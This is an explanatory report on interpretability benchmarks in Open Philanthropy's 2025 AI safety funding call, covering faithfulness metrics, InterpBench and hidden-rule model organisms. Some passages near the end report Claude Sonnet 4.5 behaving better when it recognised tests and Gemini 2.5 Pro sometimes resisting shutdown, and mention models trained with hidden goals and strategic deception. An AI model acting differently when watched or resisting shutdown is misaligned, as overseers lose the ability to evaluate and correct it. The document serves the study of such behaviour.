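# Interpretability benchmarks in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research

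## What did the 2025 call ask for?

In February 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy invited researchers to build more interpretability benchmarks, as one of 21 areas in a call for technical AI safety research. An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with scoring rules, that a good interpretability method should be able to solve. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. The field exists because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. A developer can look up every number in a finished network and still not know what computation the network performs.

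### The basic terms, in one small network

A toy example can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) use a network named frac_prevs as the running example in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it has only two layers and one trivial task. At each position in a sequence of symbols (tokens), it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. For the sequence x, a, x, c, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2.

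As the network processes the sequence, it computes internal numbers called activations. Its components are the parts that do the computing and that researchers can study separately. A transformer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another, and feed-forward blocks, which work on each position alone. In frac_prevs, a feed-forward block in the first layer marks each x, in effect producing 1, 0, 1, 0 for the sequence above. An attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position, and these averages are the answer. The two components and the link between them form the circuit for the task.

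A feature is a variable that a network represents in its activations and uses in its computation, such as "this token is an x." *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives "past tense" and "sentiment" as examples of the richer features in language models. These are much harder to find because a large network packs many features into the same activations, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The features it learns are only candidates, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that researchers must check both what a candidate means and whether it has any causal effect.

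Patching is a common way to check for a causal effect. The researcher replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another and looks at how the output changes, which takes three passes through the network, by the count in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). For frac_prevs it could go like this:

1. Run the network on x, a, x, c. The final output is 1/2.
2. Run it on x, x, x, c, where the final output is 3/4, and store what the feed-forward block computed at the second position.
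3. Run it on x, a, x, c again, but insert the stored activation at that position.

If the block marks each x and the head averages the marks, the final output in the last run rises to 3/4, even though the second token is still an a. If it stays at 1/2, something in the explanation is wrong.

With an ordinary network, nobody has an answer sheet against which to check such an explanation. With frac_prevs there is one, because its builders started from a short program and trained the network to carry out each step in a chosen component. The correct answer about a network's internals, known because someone built or trained the network to have it, is the ground truth. It is what makes scoring possible. Khan and colleagues collected 84 networks of this type, with 163 components between them, and had AI agents assign each component one of five roles. The best of the four language models they tried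 got 79% of the roles right. (Always answering with the commonest role would have scored 44%, so the agents were doing something, but the 79% is less impressive than it looks.)

### Terms and timetable

Open Philanthropy (2025) announced the call on 6 February 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. It planned to give out roughly $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, so the planned $40 million would be about a ninth of that total. An even split across 21 areas would have given each a little under $2 million,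 though the terms didn't promise one.

The main page of the call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), sorts the research areas into five clusters: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, "trust from first principles", and alternative approaches. Interpretability benchmarks are one of seven areas under model transparency. Open Philanthropy gave two motivations for the whole list. One was that AI agents near human level might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. The other was that most current safety techniques could stop working once AI systems far exceed people, when it would be necessary to predict how a system will act in untested situations. Open Philanthropy saw making a model's internal structure understandable as one way to make such predictions. It told applicants that it might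 ask them to connect their proposals to these concerns.

Applicants first sent Open Philanthropy a 300-word expression of interest, and it expected to reply within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to submit a full proposal, with a decision roughly two months later. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund computing and model access alone, a single project of six months to two years, a new academic lab, or a new or existing research organisation. Indirect costs could not exceed 10% of direct costs. Open Philanthropy called the exercise "partly an experiment" to gauge demand for such funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant.

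Every project had to study large language models or yield insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Networks like frac_prevs aren't large language models, so anyone proposing a benchmark made of them would have had to argue that its insights could plausibly transfer.

An earlier version of the page for Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) gave 15 April 2025 as the application deadline. The funder later kept the form open until 15 July for applicants it had told to revise and resubmit. It also accepted late applications from others during those three months, but held them to a high standard and replied more slowly. It dropped a 15 July deadline for full proposals and continued to consider them into August and September, with a standard that rose as staff moved to other work.

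### The benchmarks entry

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a separate guide, describes the research areas in detail (the initials stand for "technical AI safety" and "request for proposals"). In its short entry on interpretability benchmarks, Open Philanthropy first complained, with four citations, that interpretability researchers had never agreed on how to measure progress or on what evidence a claim about a network's internals requires. It then drew a parallel with AI capabilities, where similar disputes had led to good benchmarks that measured progress in a standard way and gave developers a clear target. Open Philanthropy wanted interpretability benchmarks to do both, and described the aim as measuring and catalysing "intermediate progress in understanding model internals".

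"Intermediate" is probably the important word there, because nobody can yet fully explain what goes on in a large language model. Every method would fail equally on a test that required a full explanation, so the test couldn't be used to compare them. A useful benchmark needs a goal that some methods can partly reach today.

One of the two example projects in the entry is to argue for such a goal and then turn it into a benchmark. The argument could be theoretical or conceptual, or it could start from a practical use of interpretability. The guide mentions many practical uses elsewhere, such as steering a model's behaviour, finding inputs that trigger bad behaviour, and removing knowledge so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. Applicants had to argue that success at their chosen task would be a real step towards understanding, and provide a way to score it.

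The other example project is to build collections of networks that implement a known algorithm and test whether interpretability methods can identify it. Open Philanthropy's model for this project was InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues and the source of frac_prevs. Open Philanthropy stated two preferences for projects of this type, and both amount to criticisms of InterpBench.

One of Open Philanthropy's preferences was for realistic internal structure. It wanted builders to impose as little as possible and leave much of the structure "up to the model". It reasoned that solving such a benchmark might take new ideas about how networks work, whereas a tidier benchmark would mostly reward the assumptions behind already popular methods. In InterpBench, by contrast, each step of the algorithm sits in its own component, as marking and averaging do in frac_prevs. A method that can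 only identify whole components therefore does well, and a method that can separate several computations inside one component gains no advantage.

The funder also wanted algorithms as close as possible to those that real networks use. It acknowledged that this is difficult because nobody knows which algorithms those are, and finding out is the purpose of the field. It suggested using what people do understand about language modelling to make the tasks more realistic. It also proposed training one network to implement many algorithms at the same time, as a natural next step from InterpBench. This seems a sensible place to start, since a real language model has to do many things with the same components, and a network that only counts x's does not.

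The guide lists these preferences under "nice-to-have criteria". The benchmarks entry has no eligibility criteria, so a proposal could meet neither preference and still qualify. The preferences also don't apply to a benchmark built around some other intermediate goal. Several neighbouring areas were stricter. Anyone proposing a new way to find features had to state which limitation of sparse autoencoders and their relatives the project would address. Anyone applying interpretability to a practical task had to compare it with the best black-box baseline, meaning the best result possible using only the model's inputs and outputs. The benchmarks entry also leaves open how large the networks should be and how to score a partly correct answer. The lack of eligibility criteria doesn't imply low interest, since the guide also gives none for estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals,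 which was one of the funder's favourite areas.

### Neither favoured nor discouraged

Open Philanthropy roughly ranked its areas, using a star for those it was especially eager to fund and a dagger for those where it would set a high bar for funding. On the main page, eight areas have a star, three have a dagger, and ten, including interpretability benchmarks, have no mark.

The funder advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid those marked with a dagger and "ideally choose one of the starred topics". Within model transparency, the only starred area is applications of white-box techniques (methods that use a model's internals), and the only area with a dagger is more transparent architectures. This may have mattered in practice, because a researcher who could present the same work as a benchmark or as an application had a reason to choose the application.

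Open Philanthropy stated that its list of research areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", that it was not a list of the objectively most important directions, and that its priorities would probably change. It also expected to fund some work outside all 21 areas. When Open Philanthropy (2025) posted the guide on the Alignment Forum, it described the guide as an "opinionated overview" and asked readers for feedback on the priorities. The funder drew up the list with its technical advisors, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for people who want to train with the funder's staff, says that writing a section of such a call usually involves long literature reviews and the views of many external people. Even with this outside input, the absence of a star is weak evidence about the value of benchmarks and better evidence about what the grantmakers felt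 equipped to judge and keen to fund in early 2025.

### Benchmarks under other headings

Other entries in the guide also include requests for benchmarks. The first example project under activation monitoring is "rigorous benchmarks for assessing probe quality". Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations to try to detect, for instance, that the model is about to output a falsehood. Proposals in this area had to compare their methods with strong alternatives, such as fine-tuning the model itself to act as the classifier.

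In the starred section on applications of white-box techniques, Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to measure success, where feasible, in a form that others could turn into a reproducible benchmark. A team trying to show that interpretability helps with steering, for example, could also have produced an interpretability benchmark that included a black-box comparison.

In the entry on finding feature representations, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to use a benchmark but did not ask them to build one. Applicants should, if appropriate, compare a new technique with existing ones on the suitable parts of SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen and colleagues. Open Philanthropy also warned about "hill-climbing" established metrics through small changes to existing techniques, and was more likely to fund substantial departures from them. This conflicts somewhat with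 the hope that benchmarks would give the field clear targets, since clear targets tend to encourage small changes that raise a score. The two positions are compatible if only real understanding raises the score, which may be why the funder cared so much about realistic structure.

The call's request for work on toy models is closely related. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to take small trained networks and work out completely how they function. One such network, which Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered, had already become a test bed for interpretability techniques, and Open Philanthropy worried that the field would overfit to it and its close relatives. It therefore asked for a wide range of other networks. Researchers would start with a network and then work out its internals, the reverse of InterpBench's order, but the result would also be a set of networks with known internals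 for testing methods.

Open Philanthropy could therefore have funded an interpretability benchmark under at least three headings other than "Interpretability benchmarks". A list of grants sorted by area would undercount these benchmarks, because a project described as monitoring, steering or toy models might have a benchmark as its most lasting result.

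## Why did interpretability claims seem to need benchmarks?

Open Philanthropy based its argument for benchmarks on its complaint that interpretability lacked standards and on a parallel with AI capabilities, where it said disputes had led to benchmarks. It gave no examples of those disputes and did not say that the benchmarks had settled them.

The citations for the complaint are to works by Miller, Goldowsky-Dill, Chan, Geiger and their colleagues. These are almost certainly the papers on circuit faithfulness, path patching, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction discussed below. (Geiger has written several papers on causal abstraction, so the exact one is less certain.)

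### One circuit, many scores

Faithfulness is how well a proposed explanation or circuit matches what the network computes. Researchers usually test circuits more narrowly, by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the network's performance on the task survives. They disable, or ablate, a part by overwriting its activations with zeros, with an average over many inputs, or with the activation from a different input (patching). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the scores depend on such choices.

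Their main case was a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit handles sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a number, and the gap between the numbers for "Mary" and "John" measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary". The faithfulness score is the circuit's gap as a percentage of the full network's gap.

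Wang and colleagues got 87%, which looks like a good but slightly incomplete explanation. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit again with small changes to the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate links between components instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
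| Average over a larger set of sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the second name comes first in the repeated pattern (BABA instead of ABBA) | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence and then average | Substantially higher |

Some versions gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%, which would mean that the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely than the right one. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific links at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

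A made-up example shows why the last row of the table matters. Suppose the full network's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit matches the full network's gap on neither sentence. Averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Something similar happens with the real circuit, whose scores on single sentences vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

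Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other published circuits. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a small four-layer network. It scored much better when they replaced ablated links with averages than with activations from another input. The other recalls which sport an athlete plays, in the language model Pythia 2.8B. Its accuracy fell to 0% with activations from another input, below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, because those activations always carried information about a different sport. This result is less damaging than it sounds, since the researchers who proposed the circuit only wanted to find where the recall happens.

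In all, Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate components, links or whole paths;
- what to put in place of the original activation;
- at which positions in the text to do it;
- whether to destroy the right answer or restore it;
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

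Even when a network's internals are known, the correct circuit can depend on how researchers replace activations. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network that does the same task as frac_prevs. Conmy and colleagues had earlier counted a direct link from the input to the averaging head as part of the correct circuit. The head uses this link only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the link's activation with zeros removes the position information, so the link must be in the circuit, but using the activation from another input preserves that information and makes the link unnecessary. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all using activations from other inputs, failed to fully match Conmy and colleagues' circuit. All three matched perfectly once Miller and colleagues removed the link from that circuit and adapted two of the methods to test links.

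This is good evidence for the guide's complaint, but it only partly supports the case for benchmarks. A benchmark could make scores comparable by having everyone make the same six choices, but it couldn't make those choices correct, because different choices suit different questions. Zeros are appropriate for a researcher who wants the GPT-2 circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and averages are appropriate for one who takes that step as given. The paper more modestly recommends that researchers describe their procedure precisely and think about which task they expect the circuit to do.

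### Other standards of evidence

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, wrote that there was "no consensus" on how to evaluate claims about where in a network a behaviour happens. In their test, a researcher lists the paths from input to output that supposedly matter, feeds a different input into all the other paths, and measures how much the output changes. A score of 100% means the output never changes, and 0% means the explanation does no better than the claim that no path matters. The test does not check what each part of the network computes.

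Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) introduced a method that covers both. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its activation on one input with a number greater than 3 with its activation on another such input should make no difference. The researcher makes random replacements like this throughout the network, wherever the explanation implies they are harmless, and measures how much performance remains.

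Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, asked when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network, and warned against "just-so" stories. They match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network and make the same replacement in both. The more often the outputs agree, the more faithful the interpretation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone still has to think of the right algorithm to test. Geiger and colleagues also showed how to express path patching and causal scrubbing in their framework, so the three standards are more closely related than they look.

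Scores from path patching and causal scrubbing aren't interchangeable. Redwood Research applied both methods to nearly the same explanation of induction, the ability to repeat a pattern from earlier in a text. For instance, if "Nathan" has already appeared, a network that sees another "N" will predict "athan". The usual explanation involves two attention heads, one that records which token came before each token and another that uses this record to find what followed the current token last time. On small two-layer networks, the simple version of this explanation scored 28% with path patching and 35% with causal scrubbing. After researchers allowed information to flow along more paths, the scores rose to 49% in the first round of path patching and 86% with causal scrubbing. Because the data and baselines differed, 86% isn't necessarily much better than 49%.

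The 86% figure is also unclear on its own. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together, and an explanation can pass while leaving out something important. One of the method's developers later admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret its numbers.

Other work mostly supports the guide's complaint. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies used ad-hoc evaluations and shared no theoretical foundations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposed another standard, a set of statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, is the main place where the behaviour happens, and has no unnecessary parts. For two of the six published circuits it examined, removing 20% of the links made little difference. By contrast, *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained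 on different languages, describes path patching as the most standard and widely accepted technique in its part of the field, and gives this as a reason to trust the results. But the seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared used closely related techniques in different ways.

So the complaint seems right, although several standards had been proposed, which the phrase "lack of consensus" might obscure. The four works that Open Philanthropy cited propose or criticise ways to test one explanation of one network, but none proposes a benchmark. A benchmark would have to adopt one of these tests or find another way to score answers.

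### The missing answer key

The comparison with AI capabilities is weaker. A capability benchmark usually has an answer key. If it asks for the product of two numbers, the right answer is known before any model attempts the question. Artificial networks like frac_prevs also have a key, but ordinary language models don't, so researchers have to rely on faithfulness scores instead. The GPT-2 results show how much depends on the details of how faithfulness is measured.

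In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true division into parts. They compare it with biology, where a neuron firing is a single step in one explanation and a mechanism of ion channels in another, and neither level is the single correct one. Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue because they find many narrow features or fewer broad ones, depending on their settings. Researchers often treat this variation as a flaw, but it is clearly a flaw only if there is a single correct set of features to find. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

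Benchmarks are still possible if several descriptions of frac_prevs are correct, because many more are wrong. An explanation in which the network counts a's instead of x's, for example, would fail any reasonable test. A benchmark could specify the required level of detail or accept several answers. The remaining risk is that a method gets no credit for a correct description that the benchmark's builders didn't think of, though this is much less likely in arithmetic.

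### Usefulness as a rival standard

The alternative is to test whether a method does something useful better than the best black-box baseline, without judging whether its explanation is true. The starred area on applications of white-box techniques uses this standard. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy knew of few cases where interpretability had beaten black-box methods. In one example it cited, Durmus and colleagues steered a model with sparse autoencoder features to reduce bias, and did no better than with careful prompting.

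Open Philanthropy expected many practical goals in this area to be out of reach because the best techniques were "not faithful enough", again citing Miller and Goldowsky-Dill. If poor faithfulness stops interpretability from being useful, a benchmark for faithfulness should eventually help with applications too, so Open Philanthropy probably didn't see the two areas as rivals.

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would try the simplest methods first and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a real safety goal.

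The team's main evidence was its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had judged these tools by how closely they reproduced a model's activations using few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a lower error was useful for. It learned more from testing specific predictions, such as that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false. The team still found the tools useful for finding unexpected things inside a model, but no longer thought they justified so much of the field's effort.

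Nanda's (2025) favourite example of success in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model was good at recognising tests. Researchers then suppressed the part of its activations associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stressed that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

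Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later commented on Redwood Research's post that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that he didn't expect anyone to. He therefore saw little point in measuring faithfulness and recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

An explanation can be useful without being true. The guide gives the example of a powerful probe that might detect that someone is jailbreaking a model (tricking it into breaking its rules) even if the model has no internal representation of being jailbroken. The probe would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model "knows" about the jailbreak. Open Philanthropy suggested checking for this by training the same probe on randomised labels or on a randomised model, to see how much of its success comes from the probe itself.

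A practical task may not require explaining a model's internals. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, and found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt. It had been unclear which instruction took priority, and Gemini always complied once the prompt specified this. This is a sensible way to investigate a model, but its success doesn't show whether anyone can read a network's internals.

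How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a monitor works on the cases it will be used on, its users may not care why. But Open Philanthropy wanted to predict how systems would behave in untested situations, where a method that worked for the wrong reasons could fail without warning. Usefulness can also be hard to score. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 is more informative than 0%, but checking it requires knowing how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

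A single task can meet both standards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers try to find it without being told what it was. The task was relevant to safety, and the researchers' answers could be checked against the known goal. However, Nanda's team is wary of toy models, very small language models and models built to have some property, because findings about them may not carry over to the most advanced systems. The team would want a particularly good argument for a benchmark made of networks like frac_prevs.

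### Optimising for the benchmark

Benchmarks can also distort research. Open Philanthropy warned about hill-climbing on established metrics and overfitting to one well-understood toy network, and both warnings apply to any benchmark it might fund. The months Nanda's team spent improving its sparse autoencoder scores are a fairly clear case of hill-climbing.

Automation makes this more likely, because some circuit-finding methods directly search for the highest faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues warned that a circuit with a good average may be partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones, as in the example with gaps of 3 and 2. They encouraged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. A usefulness test can also mislead. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model openly writes that it should lie, which could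 do very well on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception.

Open Philanthropy sought to prevent overfitting to one toy network by funding many different ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends regularly looking for ways that doing well on a task could fail to reflect progress toward the real goal, and changing the task when that happens. However, each change to a benchmark's tasks makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

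## How does a test with a known answer work, and when does it mislead?

Researchers can only be sure how a network works internally if they put the mechanism there themselves. They can write a program directly into the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it turns inputs into activations. Or they can train the network until chosen components play the roles of the program's variables. InterpBench, the guide's example of this kind of project, combines both methods.

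### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language in which each operation corresponds roughly to a feed-forward block or an attention head. The compiler builds each part using a library of hand-designed components, places it in a layer after whatever it depends on, and fills in the weights.

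The program for frac_prevs has only two operations. A program that sorts distinct numbers is slightly longer. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted order. A second attention head then moves the number there.

The correct answer is certain for a network compiled by Tracr, but the network is unlike a language model. Tracr gives every variable its own space in the activations, whereas features in a language model share space. The compiled frac_prevs has 14 numbers at each position: 12 encode the input, one records whether the token is an x, and one holds the running fraction. Most weights are zero, so a method that did little more than look for nonzero weights might do well on the test.

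### Training a network to have the answer

The alternative starts from a patching test, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) using an algorithm that adds three numbers. The algorithm computes S = x1 + x2, then y = S + x3. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Replacing S in the first run with this 9 should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If some component of a network holds S, patching its value from the second run into the first should also give 12.

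One pair of inputs isn't enough to show which sum a component holds. The output here would also be 12 if the component held x2 + x3 (11 + 1) or x1 + x3 (10 + 2), because each number in the second input is 3 larger than the matching number in the first. Patching from (4, 6, 9) instead would give 13 for x1 + x2, 16 for x2 + x3 and 15 for x1 + x3. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs.

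Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. The builder assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network, makes the same replacement in the algorithm and the network, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's. In the sum example, the builder trains the patched network to output 12.

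A tiny network from the same work shows why ordinary training on correct outputs isn't enough. It should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. One part should carry the first input and another part the second, but each also picks up a little of the other. The network adds the two parts and outputs "true" if the total is above 1. When both inputs are true, the total is 1.05, and the network gets all four input combinations right. But if the first part comes from a run where only the first input was true (0.45) and the second part from a run where only the second was true (0.50), the total is 0.95. The network then outputs "false", although both parts stand for "true". The network agreed with the algorithm on 26 of the 32 possible patches (81.25%). After a single training update on one of the failures, it agreed on all 32.

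### The stricter version in InterpBench

Interchange training never patches the components that have no role in the algorithm, so they can still affect the output. One of them could add x3 to the total and another could subtract it. Every patch of S would still give the right answer, even though the supposed circuit leaves out part of the model's computation.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, closed this gap by patching the spare components too and penalising the network if its output changed. Their training has three loss terms, or penalties for wrong outputs. For the sum, with (1, 2, 3) as the input and (4, 5, 6) as the source of the patch, they would work like this:

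| Loss term | What the builder patches | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | The component that should hold S | 12 |
| Strictness | A component outside the circuit | 6 |
| Behaviour | Nothing | 6 |

Gupta and colleagues gave the interchange and behaviour terms a weight of 1 and the strictness term a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained their main networks until each one passed every patch in a validation set, which usually took 1 to 8 hours on one graphics card.

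InterpBench contains 86 networks. For each of 85 of them, Tracr turned a program into a known circuit, and the researchers then trained a new, more natural network to have the same circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from an earlier collection called TracrBench. The last network has a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for "John and Mary" sentences.

Spare components often affected the output without the strictness term, but with it, patching a single spare component in the main networks changed at most 9% of outputs and usually none. The weights were also much closer to those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's were. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, one set of weights in frac_prevs was 0.16 away from the ordinarily trained network, compared with 6.87 for the version straight from Tracr.

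### Scoring a method

Suppose the true circuit for the sum has three components: one for S, one that carries x3, and one that adds them. A method names four components, two of them correct. Its precision, the share of the components it named that are correct, is 2/4 = 1/2. Its recall, the share of the true circuit that it found, is 2/3. Both numbers matter, because a method could get perfect recall by naming every component in the network.

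Precision and recall depend on how many components a method selects, and most methods can be set to select more or fewer. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured performance across many settings, using links between components. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random link from the circuit above a random link outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

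They ran five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each link if patching it makes little difference. Subnetwork Probing learns which parts it can switch off, and has one version for components and another for links. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every link at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps. Gupta and colleagues plotted the scores and compared them statistically:

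| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC has the higher score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing (components) | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork Probing (links) | 54% | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand showed no clear winner between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, so the known answers did help. But Gupta and colleagues concluded that ACDC was substantially better than both versions of Subnetwork Probing, which seems too strong for the links version because a 54% chance is close to even and falls below their own threshold for a small effect. They also called EAP-IG "as good as ACDC" because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 16 networks that is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

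EAP's poor result may partly come from how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained them to a perfect score. A method that relies on gradients, as EAP does, could therefore do worse on these networks than on ordinary ones.

### How reliable is the answer key?

The known circuits also depend on how researchers disable components, the same problem that Miller and colleagues found with published circuits. InterpBench networks learned to ignore patches from other inputs, but not zeros. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit changed at least 75% of outputs when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages at once also caused large errors. In the frac_prevs network, whose outputs are fractions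 between 0 and 1, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original and only 84% stayed within 0.25.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits might not be "entirely true", but noted that many researchers consider zeroing components unreliable and that disabling many at once is a harsh test. For 69 networks they added later, they patched a random half of the spare components together, so that the components couldn't learn to back each other up.

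Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, found that the benchmark also has fewer distinct circuits than networks. They considered 84 of the networks and dropped 48 whose circuits duplicated those of eight others. Duplicates are to be expected, because many of the programs apply one function to each number separately (squares, cubes, sines), and such programs can all have the same circuit. They dropped another network because the released version was defective. They also trained 30 new networks with InterpBench's method, but 21 failed a check that they reproduced the original program's behaviour, so anyone who skipped the check would have had the wrong answer key for most of the new networks.

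Tan and colleagues then trained a network to recognise circuits from examples with known answers. Its median AUROC was 0.946 on 16 networks not used in its training. Another new method, which was not given any known answers, scored 0.950. With scores this high, small networks that each do one task may leave little room to tell good methods apart.

### The guide's two criticisms

Open Philanthropy objected that InterpBench gives each step of an algorithm its own component. In a more natural network, one feed-forward block might compute both x1 + x2 and whether x3 is even, and InterpBench doesn't test whether a method can separate the two. The scoring is even coarser for attention heads, because a method that finds any part of a head gets credit for the whole head.

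The funder's other objection was that the algorithms may be unlike those that real models learn. A programmer might add the first two numbers and then the third, but a trained network need not follow that order. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers five states that a small GPT-2 model might be in partway through the same sum. It might have added nothing yet, any one of the three pairs, or all three numbers. A benchmark with only the programmer's version gives little information about whether a method would detect the others.

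The proposed remedies were to constrain the network less and to train it on many algorithms at once. Gupta and colleagues had suggested similar changes. A builder could assign S to a small part of a component's activations, rather than to the whole component, and leave the rest free. If the same network also had to sort numbers and count letters, it would probably have to reuse components. That would make it a better test for sparse autoencoders, which Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate because their networks have so few features.

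With looser constraints, the builder controls less of the network and so knows less about it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the network's size. A benchmark with more natural networks might have to accept several circuits as correct, or stop scoring circuits and test whether a method helps predict what the network will do.

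### Predicting a hidden rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used prediction as the test in *Pando*. They trained hidden rules into Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each rule is a decision tree, a short series of questions that ends in yes or no. A rule for buying cars, for instance, might depend on the year and the colour. Every input lists ten such fields, and the rule uses between one and four of them. The trained models are model organisms, which means their builders gave them a known property so that others could test methods for finding it.

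If a model reveals its rule when asked, a tool could appear to work without finding anything inside the model. Zhong and colleagues controlled for this by training some models to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some to give only the answer. They trained 20 models for each combination of explanation type, number of fields and scenario (cars, films and breaches of a safety policy), for a total of 720 models.

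An AI agent then saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those inputs. It wrote down its best guess at the rule, and a second AI model applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The black-box baselines used the ten examples alone or added the model's own explanation. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanation | False explanation |
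|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

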